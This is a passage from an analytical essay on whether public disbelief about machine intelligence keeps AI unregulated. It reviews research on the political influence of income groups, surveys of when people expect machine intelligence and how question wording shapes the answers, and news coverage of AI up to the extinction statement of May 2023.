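Critics have challenged the result on several grounds. Bashir (2015) pointed out that average and affluent Americans want such similar things that a model may not be able to separate the influence of the two groups. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error, where 1 would be a perfect match. He simulated data in which average citizens had real influence, with a b₁ of about 0.4, and ran the same kind of analysis on them many times. In more than 20% of the runs, the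 estimate of their influence was essentially zero.

The original researchers replied that Bashir's simulated data did not match theirs and that a high correlation does not break any assumption of their method. The central disagreement is about how precise their estimate is. They reported a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.08 for b₁. If that is right, a true value of 0.4 would produce an estimate near zero less than once in 100,000 tries, so Bashir's simulation must be unlike the real data. If the simulation is sound, the reported standard error is far too small. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives some reason to doubt the standard error, because he found that the result changes a good deal with the size of the correction for survey error, and nobody knows exactly how large that correction should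 be.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took a simpler approach, counting how often each income group got its way. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That near-even record is weak evidence of equal influence, because 67 of the middle's 87 wins were changes that the affluent wanted and the government never made. Most proposals fail in Washington, so a group with no influence would still "win" many such contests by preferring the status quo. The success rate of proposals is more informative. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent majority favoured, and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. This suggests an advantage for the affluent, though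 much smaller than the headlines about oligarchy implied.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them. Enns agreed in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this kind of coincidence can be worrying, though he and Gilens disagreed about how common it is. Coincidence protects ordinary people only while richer people want the same things. If shareholders in AI companies want light regulation and office workers want their jobs protected, the workers will need influence of their own.

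The newest criticism concerns a method Gilens used in earlier work. To separate rich from poor, he looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points, and found that policy hardly followed the poor at all. Enns shows that choosing cases this way can hide real influence, through an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The figures below are invented, with equal numbers of policies in the two groups where support is 50%.

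| Support among the poor | Policies the rich like more: share passed | Policies the poor like more: share passed | All policies: share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | none in this group | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | none in this group | 30% | 30% |

In both groups of policies, an extra thirty points of support among the poor raises the share passed by ten points. In the last column their support seems to make no difference, because the policies that the rich like more pass more often and also have the least support among the poor.

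Enns thinks the views of rich and poor are too similar for these data to show whether the two groups have equal influence. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinion predicted policy about as well as the positions of interest groups did, but that test can't show whose opinion within the public counted.

The statistician Andrew Gelman wondered how much of the political conclusion had changed. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?* (2026), he suggested to Enns that most people read "politicians listen to the rich" as a relative claim, and that it still seemed true. Enns replied that many people had taken the claim of no influence literally, which mattered because they might conclude there was nothing they could do.

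The data also leave out the very rich, who matter most to the argument about AI. Gilens and Page used people at the 90th percentile of income as a stand-in, but Enns notes that this income is roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn between them. Gilens and Page defended their choice with a 2011 survey in which the top 2% of earners held views much closer to those of the top 10% than to the average person's. Even so, their results don't measure how much billionaires can influence policy.

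The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence is therefore not established, though the affluent and organised business probably have more. This is encouraging for people who want to persuade the public about AI, because persuasion is worthwhile only if the public can affect what happens. But they face another obstacle, which the economist Mancur Olson described. A woman who expects machine intelligence next year will benefit from a good safety law whether or not she attends a hearing, so she has little reason to go. If everyone in her position stays at home, officials will hear mainly from the companies.

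### The argument that people react when they see the danger

In 2016 the researcher Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of predicting disasters as though nobody would try to prevent them. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Twentieth-century forecasters predicted shortages of one resource after another, but people often found substitutes or new supplies. Many computers stored the year as two digits, and programmers spent years fixing them before 2000.

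Schubert suggested two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. Second, forecasters mix up predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster unless we act" is a weak slogan because everyone knows that somebody will act, so people who want action tend to say only that there will be a disaster, and their prediction turns out wrong if they succeed.

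Applied to AI, this is an objection to the third step of the argument about disbelief, that officials leave the matter alone because nobody presses them. The public may yet start to press them. People who have never thought about when AI will match human abilities could still demand action after a chatbot empties their parents' bank account or their employer replaces a whole department with AI.

Schubert offered the bias as one reason to think that forecasts are too gloomy, which other reasons might outweigh. Readers of his essay replied with counterexamples, including the collapse of fisheries and climate change, both of which went ahead despite plenty of warning. One reader observed that nobody had collected a fair sample of past warnings to see how they turned out, so the examples on either side prove little. Even a fair sample would leave out any disaster that killed everyone, because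 nobody would be left to record it.

People who worry about disbelief reply that AI may not leave enough time to react. Fixing the date problem was unusually easy to organise because everybody knew the deadline and could test their computers in advance. AI has no agreed deadline, which was Yudkowsky's point about the missing fire alarm. People also usually learn from dangers that strike repeatedly on a small scale, as when a restaurant cleans its kitchen after making a few customers ill. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a forum post, argues that dangers to human survival mostly do not give such quick, repeated feedback.

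When the government made one of the policy changes that Gilens and Page studied, it usually did so within about two years of the poll. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years. If legislators began drafting a law after a serious accident, AI might be very different by the time the law took effect.

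But the calculation doesn't show that people would be too slow, because longer tasks don't necessarily mean greater danger, and governments can move much faster than usual in an emergency. In March 2020 many of them closed schools within days of deciding that COVID was out of control. Shumer's comparison of AI with the start of the pandemic therefore supports both sides, since governments reacted quickly but only after the virus had spread.

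Schubert's optimism looks reasonable if weaker systems cause trouble first, because people will then get warnings they can survive. But a fast reaction won't help if the first serious failure involves an AI that nobody can switch off.

### What each view predicts

Each view implies something researchers could look for. Quiet politics and Gilens and Page's result need separate rows because they lead to different expectations once an issue becomes prominent.

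| View | If people come to expect machine intelligence sooner | When officials will restrain the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief keeps people quiet | They ask for stricter rules and do something to get them | After many voters start to expect it soon |
| Hype concentrates power | They feel resigned, or leave the matter to the companies | Less often, the more officials believe the companies' forecasts |
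| Quiet politics | Little changes unless AI also starts to decide votes | When the issue is prominent, even if business objects |
| Gilens and Page | They may want different rules but don't get them | When affluent people or organised groups want it, whatever the polls say |
| People react to visible danger | Little changes until something goes wrong | Soon after a visible harm, even if few people expect machine intelligence |

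The clearest contrast is between disbelief and hype. Researchers could test the two views by persuading some people that machine intelligence is close. If those people then wanted more control over it, the result would count against O'Sullivan's account of the public. If they became more fatalistic, it would count against the argument about disbelief. The wording of the message would matter, because telling people that AI is coming soon might have the opposite effect from telling them that nobody can stop it.

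The hype argument also implies that company leaders talk about imminent superintelligence most when they are raising money or opposing regulation, and that journalists mostly repeat what they say. If the leaders instead play down the prospect when legislators are watching, belief in it probably isn't helping them there.

New laws will be harder to interpret. Schubert would expect a state to pass a strict AI law a month after a chatbot scandal, and so would Culpepper, since a scandal makes an issue prominent. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need a place where AI became a major election issue without any scandal, perhaps because of a campaign or a film. A strict law there would favour Culpepper. If large majorities demanded a strict law, voted on it and still got nothing because business objected, that would favour Gilens and Page over Culpepper.

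## When people expect machine intelligence, and how the question changes the answer

In June 2018 the typical American thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within ten years. In 2024 seven in ten Swedes said machines would never do every type of job as well as people. The argument about disbelief starts from the claim that most people do not expect machine intelligence soon, which seems false in the American survey and true in the Swedish one. Opinion may differ between the two countries, but the researchers also asked very different questions.

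### Surveys in which people expect it early

In its 2018 survey, GovAI asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. To qualify, machines had to beat the median person at almost every economically relevant task, including the common-sense questions involved in a travel agent's work. The definition excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Few respondents dismissed the idea, and three-quarters gave at least a 30% chance by 2028 and at least a 70% chance by 2068.

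GovAI compared these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The public's average reached 50% in 2026, and the researchers' in 2061. The researchers were asked about a harder target, machines better than all humans at all tasks, but GovAI doubted that this explained much of the 35-year gap. A pilot in July 2017 that used another definition had produced similar public forecasts of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

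That defence is weaker than it sounds. GovAI said the pilot used the definition from the researchers' survey, but the definition it printed requires only "the intelligence of an average human being". The pilot therefore shows that the public's forecasts change little between two fairly easy targets, but the public was not asked about the hard one.

The ten-year answers are also spread almost evenly around the middle of the scale, with a quarter of people at 30% or below and a quarter at 70% or above. That spread could reflect real expectations, or it could come from people who have no idea and answer near fifty-fifty. The 195 respondents with degrees in computing or engineering were a little more cautious, with medians of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068.

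The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a gap in the same direction. According to GovAI, the median AI expert in his survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, while the median non-expert gave even odds by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they had already shown some interest in the subject.

The earliest dates come from the Sentience Institute, a research group that runs a survey called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). In 2023 the median American in the survey expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute gave no definitions, to record how people understood the terms unaided. Respondents evidently used them differently from researchers, who usually treat AGI and human-level AI as much the same thing. The median forecasts put those two three years apart, but put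 human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time. To someone unfamiliar with the term, "artificial general intelligence" might just mean AI that can help with a bit of everything, which ChatGPT already did in 2023.

In a later wave of AIMS, in November and December 2024, 35% of 1,099 American adults thought that sentient AI (AI with experiences such as pain or pleasure) was possible, 25% thought it was not, and 40% were unsure, according to *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. AIMS also asks people when AI will be sentient, in a question that begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now". Sentience is different from intelligence, but the example shows that a survey can produce a median date for something that many people aren't sure is possible.

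Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, reported that 55% of Americans polled by Public First expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. In May 2024 the end of the 2030s was more than fifteen years away, so the figure does not show that most Americans expected machine intelligence in the near term. It is also unclear how capable they thought an AI with a human level of intelligence would be. When Public First asked which past technology came closest to AI in importance, people pointed to the computer or the Internet, and did not see AI as being as transformative as electricity or the printing press. Someone who expects a machine as intelligent as a person but ranks it with the Internet is probably imagining a program that can pass exams and hold a conversation, rather than one that could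 run the company she works for.

### Surveys in which most people do not

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) drew a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults rather than using an opt-in panel. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 of them (25%) completed the questionnaire online or on paper. The researchers acknowledge that people who care about AI may have been more likely to reply.

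For each of six developments, the researchers first asked whether AI would lead to it. Only people who said yes then chose a period, from less than a year to more than twenty years. The table shows four of the six, with the periods added together.

| Will AI lead to this? | Yes, within ten years | Yes, later | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| A very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
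| Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

The row about jobs is the closest to machine intelligence, though it also covers physical work. Most Swedes who doubted that this development would come soon said it would never happen, and they far outnumbered those who expected it at all. Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that people projected developments like AGI "beyond 20 years", but only about one in five of those who expected this one put it that far away, and 46% expected it within ten years. People more often saw superintelligence as distant, and most who expected it put it more than ten years away.

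In the table, more people expected superintelligence that nobody can control (33.9%) than machines that can do every job (28.4%), which looks odd. At least one Swede in twenty must have expected the former without the latter. That position is coherent, since a machine could be better at strategy than any general and still be unable to install a boiler, but another explanation fits the rest of the data better.

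Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The group they called ambivalent made up 42% of the total, and its members had a 65% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence, a 70% chance of expecting mass unemployment and a 69% chance of expecting serious damage to democracy. In the optimistic group, 47% of the total, the chances were 11%, 21% and 14%. Many people seem to have answered each question according to whether they think AI is good or bad news. "Superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control" are clearly bad news, while a robot that can do any job just sounds far-fetched.

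The other evidence of disbelief comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts of outcomes that can later be measured. It has 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The public group consists largely of "especially engaged participants in previous research". The institute weights this group's answers to match the population, which can correct for an excess of graduates but not easily for an excess of people who enjoy filling in forecasting surveys.

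*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the public usually expected less AI progress than experts did. In LEAP's first three rounds, the public's median forecast predicted less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert said 18%. The public expected AI to score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the experts expected 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an exception from a later round, in which the public expected three companies with at most five employees each to be worth $10 billion apiece by 2031 and the experts expected this by 2032.

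To test whether careless answers explained the gap between the public and experts, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not. Neither group systematically expected faster progress than the other. If carelessness had caused the gap, the better forecasters should have been closer to the experts.

LEAP's method may encourage modest forecasts. When asked about the share of working hours that AI would assist with, respondents saw an estimate that the share was then about 2%. Next to that figure, 10% looks bold. GovAI's respondents in 2018 had no such number to start from, which may be one reason why the public seems to expect faster progress in that survey than in LEAP. The difference between the two surveys is therefore poor evidence that Americans became more sceptical in the years between them.

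In LEAP's April and May 2026 round, the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, and experts expected it by 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, and the groups nearly agreed, at 3 hours for the public and 3.4 for the experts. The public's two medians imply that going from three hours to eight, about 1.4 doublings, will take roughly ten years. It would take ten months if the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate for the 50% horizon. The experts' date is also slow by that standard. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, so AI had reached the public's forecast for December before the survey closed.

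This is the best evidence that the public expects AI progress to come later than experts do. But it concerns software tasks, and a system that can write a day's worth of code may still be far from doing most intellectual work.

The public in LEAP also changed its mind less than the other groups. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts who answered both times raised their rating by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. The public raised its rating by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. These ratings measure impact, so we can't tell from them whether anyone now expects machine intelligence sooner.

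### Two majorities in one poll

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults online between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 61% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better without ever overtaking human intelligence. In the same poll, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task. An editor could have used the first result to report that Americans reject machine intelligence, or the second to report that they expect it.

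The two figures add up to 125%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 25% of people must have called both statements likely.

Some of them may have been consistent. A machine could equal people at every task without surpassing them. A churchgoer might also think that a computer will one day do any sum or write any essay, but that human intelligence includes a kind of wisdom it will never have. "Somewhat likely" is also a weak claim, and someone looking at a grey sky could apply it to both rain and a dry afternoon.

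Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, could also produce the overlap. Suppose the two statements are opposites, everyone leans one way or the other, and people call both likely only out of this habit. Then 25% are agreeing out of habit, 39% really expect AI to do any intellectual task (64 minus 25), and 36% really think it will never surpass people (61 minus 25). The two clear majorities would become a near-even split. If 10% of people called neither statement likely, the habitual group would have to be 35%, leaving 29% and 26% who really hold each view. These figures are illustrations, because the published percentages don't show why anyone agreed with both statements.

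AIMS provides separate evidence that the direction of a question matters. In 2023, 71% of people supported government regulation that slows AI down. When the Sentience Institute instead asked whether people opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two shares add up to 108%, which could not happen if people answered the same way regardless of the question's direction.

Pollsters can avoid this problem by making people choose one answer, so that nobody can agree with everything. In each round of a tracking question that Our World in Data reproduces, about a thousand Americans choose whether most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become more intelligent, or they never will. They can also answer "None of these" or "Don't know". But the question doesn't ask for a date, so someone who says robots will be able to become more intelligent could mean by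 2030 or by 2300.

### Definitions, and room to answer "never"

Experts are sensitive to wording too. In 2023 Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation being fully automatable, the date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their own question, about "all types of jobs", resembles the occupation question and may have made Swedes more sceptical.

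Public First's poll and the Swedish survey are roughly comparable because both date from 2024 and cover almost the same period. In the first, 55% of Americans expected AI with human-level intelligence by about the end of 2039, while in the second, 20% of Swedes expected machines that could do every type of job by then. Nationality and sampling must account for some of the 35-point gap, and nobody can say exactly how much comes from the wording. But it's much easier to believe that a chatbot will soon be as clever as a person than to picture a machine that can do everything a midwife or a roofer does.

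Many Americans already think AI has overtaken people in some respects. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), a July poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 44% said AI was better than humans at answering questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse. Someone who thinks AI already reasons better than their friends could sensibly tell a pollster that human-level AI is two years away without expecting it to do their job.

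How researchers treat "never" matters as much as the definition. In the Swedish answers about jobs, the median is "never" if analysts count everyone, but it falls at the low end of the 11–15 year range if they count only the people who named a period. Journalists could therefore use the same answers to report that Swedes expect human-level machines in about eleven years, or that they don't expect them at all.

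Offering "never" can also inflate disbelief if people without a view have no option of their own. The Swedish question had only two answers, that AI will lead to such machines or that it will not. Someone who had never thought about it had to pick one or skip the question, as about one respondent in eleven did, and rejecting a startling claim is probably easier than accepting it. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, which asked about eight specific tasks, no more than 40% said "never" to any one of them. This suggests that far fewer people than the Swedish 72% firmly say no when they can picture what they are judging.

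Insincere answers in opt-in panels are unlikely to explain the early dates Americans give. Suppose that 8% of a sample are "bogus" respondents, the share Pew found, and that all of them enter a very small number of years. The published median would then be the answer at about the 46th percentile of sincere respondents. A shift that small would probably not reduce a typical answer from twenty years to two.

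### Opinions formed during the interview

Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, offered a more radical explanation for conflicting polls in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many had changed their answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled those from 1958 more than those from 1956. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they didn't. The pattern fitted a mixture of a few people with fixed views and many who answered more or less at random. Converse called the second group's answers "non-attitudes".

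His theory is a reason to be careful with Public First's steady result of 56% and then 55%, because a stable total doesn't show that individual opinions are stable. If a thousand people toss coins every year, about half will get heads each time, even though most individuals' results will change at some point. To test for stable opinions, researchers would need to ask the same members of the public for a date twice, some months apart, and compare each person's answers.

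John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), thought Converse had been too harsh. In his account, people hold many scraps of information and feeling about a subject, often contradictory, and have never combined them into a single opinion. They answer a pollster from whichever scraps come to mind first, which the wording and the previous question partly determine. A woman may remember that a chatbot invented a recipe with glue in it, and also that it drafted her appeal against a parking fine in ten seconds. She thinks of the recipe when asked whether AI will "never surpass human intelligence" and of the appeal when asked whether it will do any intellectual task, so she can sincerely give conflicting answers.

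Zaller's theory explains the Yahoo/YouGov result without assuming that anyone was careless or confused. It also fits the Swedish groups, whose answers followed their general feeling about AI. Acquiescence would only make people lean towards "likely" whatever the statement, so it cannot explain why 72% of Swedes rejected the idea of machines that do every job.

Other surveys show that many people have no ready answer. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) asked 1,005 American adults in July 2025 how AI would affect human abilities, such as curiosity and decision-making, by 2035. They were more likely than experts to answer "don't know". In the 2024 wave of AIMS, the researchers put the same questions to a second sample from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In that sample, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, against 29% of the main sample, and 25% were unsure whether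 any existing AI is sentient, against 38%. LEAP recruits much of its public sample from experienced study participants, so it may well understate how many Americans have no settled view.

### What experts expect

The public expects machine intelligence earlier than some experts do and later than others. The dates in the table come from Murphy and colleagues, the Sentience Institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, Fors Connolly and colleagues, and GovAI. Except for the company leaders' dates, each is the date by which the group thought machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts.

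| Who, and when they answered | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, 2024–2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 |
| Metaculus forecasters, December 2023 | AGI, by the site's own test | 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, by a very strict definition | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
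| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Automation of every occupation | 2116 |

The LEAP date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

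LEAP also asked the experts when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 could answer 2050 if she thinks her colleagues will argue about it for a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in 2025, about which of three scenarios the average panellist would say in 2030 best matched the world. Experts gave 23% to the scenario with the fastest progress. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found a mistake in how it had described a question of this kind.

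Experts disagree with one another about as much as the public disagrees with them, so a citizen who wanted to defer to the experts would have no single date to adopt. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. It made little difference whether the experts were computer scientists, economists, policy specialists or people in the industry.

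Only the company leaders and the Metaculus forecasters in the table expected AI at this level within ten years, so expecting it later is a respectable expert opinion. Experts who think it will never arrive are much harder to find. Even LEAP's median expert, using a very strict definition, gave only a 20% chance that the panel would not recognise AGI this century. The Swedes who answered "never" are therefore further from expert opinion than anyone who gave a late date.

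### Which kind of disbelief the surveys support

Inattention fits the evidence best. The typical answer ranges from two years to never, depending on whether pollsters ask about tasks, jobs or intelligence. A public that firmly believed machine intelligence was far away would say so in response to all three questions. The 40% of Americans who could not say whether sentient AI is possible, and the quarter or more who called both of Yahoo/YouGov's statements likely, seem more like undecided people than committed sceptics.

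Some people do deny that machine intelligence is coming, but nobody has measured this denial well. A sizeable minority of Americans ruled out each of Anthropic's eight tasks, and many of the Swedes who said no presumably meant it. The idea that people think machine intelligence is far off has the least support as a description of the whole public. That belief appears clearly in LEAP's forecasts about software and in the Swedish answers about superintelligence, but the Swedes who expected machines to do every job often expected this soon.

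This is awkward for the argument about disbelief, which assumes that people stay quiet because they think machine intelligence is a long way off. People without a settled date can still have strong feelings about AI, and 65% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that it was advancing too quickly. The argument could instead be that people don't ask for a say because the prospect has never really come to their attention. This version has some direct support. Dupont and colleagues reported in 2024 that 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence. The true share may be higher, since the question has to mention the goal and some people don't like to admit that something is news to them. Only 23% thought that trying to build a superintelligence was a good idea. People who first hear of the plan from a pollster have had no chance to object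 to it, whenever they expect it to succeed.

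## How the press has covered the prospect of machine intelligence

Most people don't read research papers about AI, so they learn where it is heading mainly from the news, films or using a chatbot. If much of the public has never seriously considered machine intelligence, one reason may be that journalists have written about it too rarely or given readers little reason to take it seriously. Researchers have measured how often reporters cover AI, how hopeful the articles are and whom they quote. They have paid less attention to the articles' predictions of when machine intelligence will arrive, although the argument about disbelief depends on those predictions.

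### Electronic brains

Journalists compared computers to minds before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In the late 1940s and the 1950s, newspapers often called the new machines "electronic brains". Time put a Harvard computer on its cover in January 1950 and asked whether man could build a superman. In July 1958 the New York Times reported on a demonstration of the perceptron, an early learning machine that had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The US Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

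Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, examined this early coverage in a 1993 article, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*. She argued that reporters' exaggerated comparisons had helped give the public a false picture of what computers could do. On her account, people believed too much, but exaggeration can also lead to doubt later. Someone who read in 1950 that machines could think, and then saw them used for routine work such as printing electricity bills, had good reason to doubt the next announcement.

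The psychologist Miller (1966), in *Thinking machines*, described an "enormous outpouring" of books and articles on minds and machines, which had grown as the machines became more complex. Data on newspaper coverage from this period is limited. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected the short summaries of New York Times articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. In the 1950s "robot" mostly referred to missiles, and in the next two decades it mostly referred to spacecraft. Counting those two words misses articles about electronic brains, so the low figures don't show that the paper ignored thinking machines.

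### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz searched the full text of more than three million articles from 1986 to 2016 and pulled out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about the future of AI, and tick any hopes or concerns it expressed, from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of human control.

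Coverage fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or about eight a year, so the tripling is based on small numbers. One worker's tick was enough to count as a mention. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule for military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Such mistakes would add noise to the trend, but they would create a false rise only if they became more common over time.

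A hopeful article also need not suggest that machine intelligence is near. One paragraph in the collection described software that could tell whether a patient had remembered to drink, which is good news about AI but gives no reason to think a machine will soon do a lawyer's job. Fast and Horvitz thought the growing worry about control suggested that more of the public believed dangerous AI might soon be possible, and they found a similar rise in Reddit comments. But a person who worries about losing control of AI may expect it to happen in 2100, and the workers were not asked to record when the writer expected anything to happen.

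### AI as company news

British coverage of AI in 2018 was mostly about what industry was doing. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned new industry products, such as running shoes and sex robots, or industry announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).

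Brennen complained that reporters were repeating the industry's claims and treating AI as a private commercial matter, which made public action seem less relevant. If he is right, coverage could discourage people from asking for a say without changing when they expect machine intelligence to arrive. For example, people who read about AI only in phone reviews would have little reason to contact their MP about it, because the reviews treat it as a product feature like the camera. They would also get the impression that AI is already here and fairly modest.

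The press quoted a small group of academics. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier research in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space given to such experts in Britain and the US. Few reporters specialised in the subject either. Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four British and American outlets.

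### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although their abstract says tenfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so even the lower figure could be too high.

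They then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as one person warning another. The share of labels that were warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release. The share of articles with any language of danger rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying these shares by the average number of AI articles a month gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and about 377 after it. Readers therefore saw far more talk of danger mainly because the press published far more articles about AI.

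The researchers also read 400 of the danger sentences themselves, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, it was often neutral or helped prevent some other harm. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses such as fraud, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences. Sentences in which AI itself thinks, knows or speaks, the modern equivalent of the electronic brain, fell slightly as a share of the total.

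Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, called the early coverage "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. His later research suggests that extinction was a fairly rare subject. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI, 50.6% concerned harms to society, such as lost jobs or deception in elections, and only 7.24% concerned existential risks, including extinction and loss of control.

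The researchers started with 42,853 articles about AI. If the articles about existential risk were all among those reporting harm, they made up a little under 3% of the total, so someone who read one article about AI every day would have seen about one on existential risk a month. This estimate is rough because the language model put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked it against their own labels, and the sample left out most articles behind paywalls.

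The political leaning of an outlet seems to affect how powerful its readers think AI is. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared how American outlets wrote about failures of AI safety. Right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might escape control or wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones focused on AI that works badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards anyone can break. Regular readers of right-leaning outlets might come to expect machine intelligence, and those of left-leaning outlets might conclude that the technology is too weak to achieve it. However, the paper supports this comparison with examples but no counts, and only about 6% of the American articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning.

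### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

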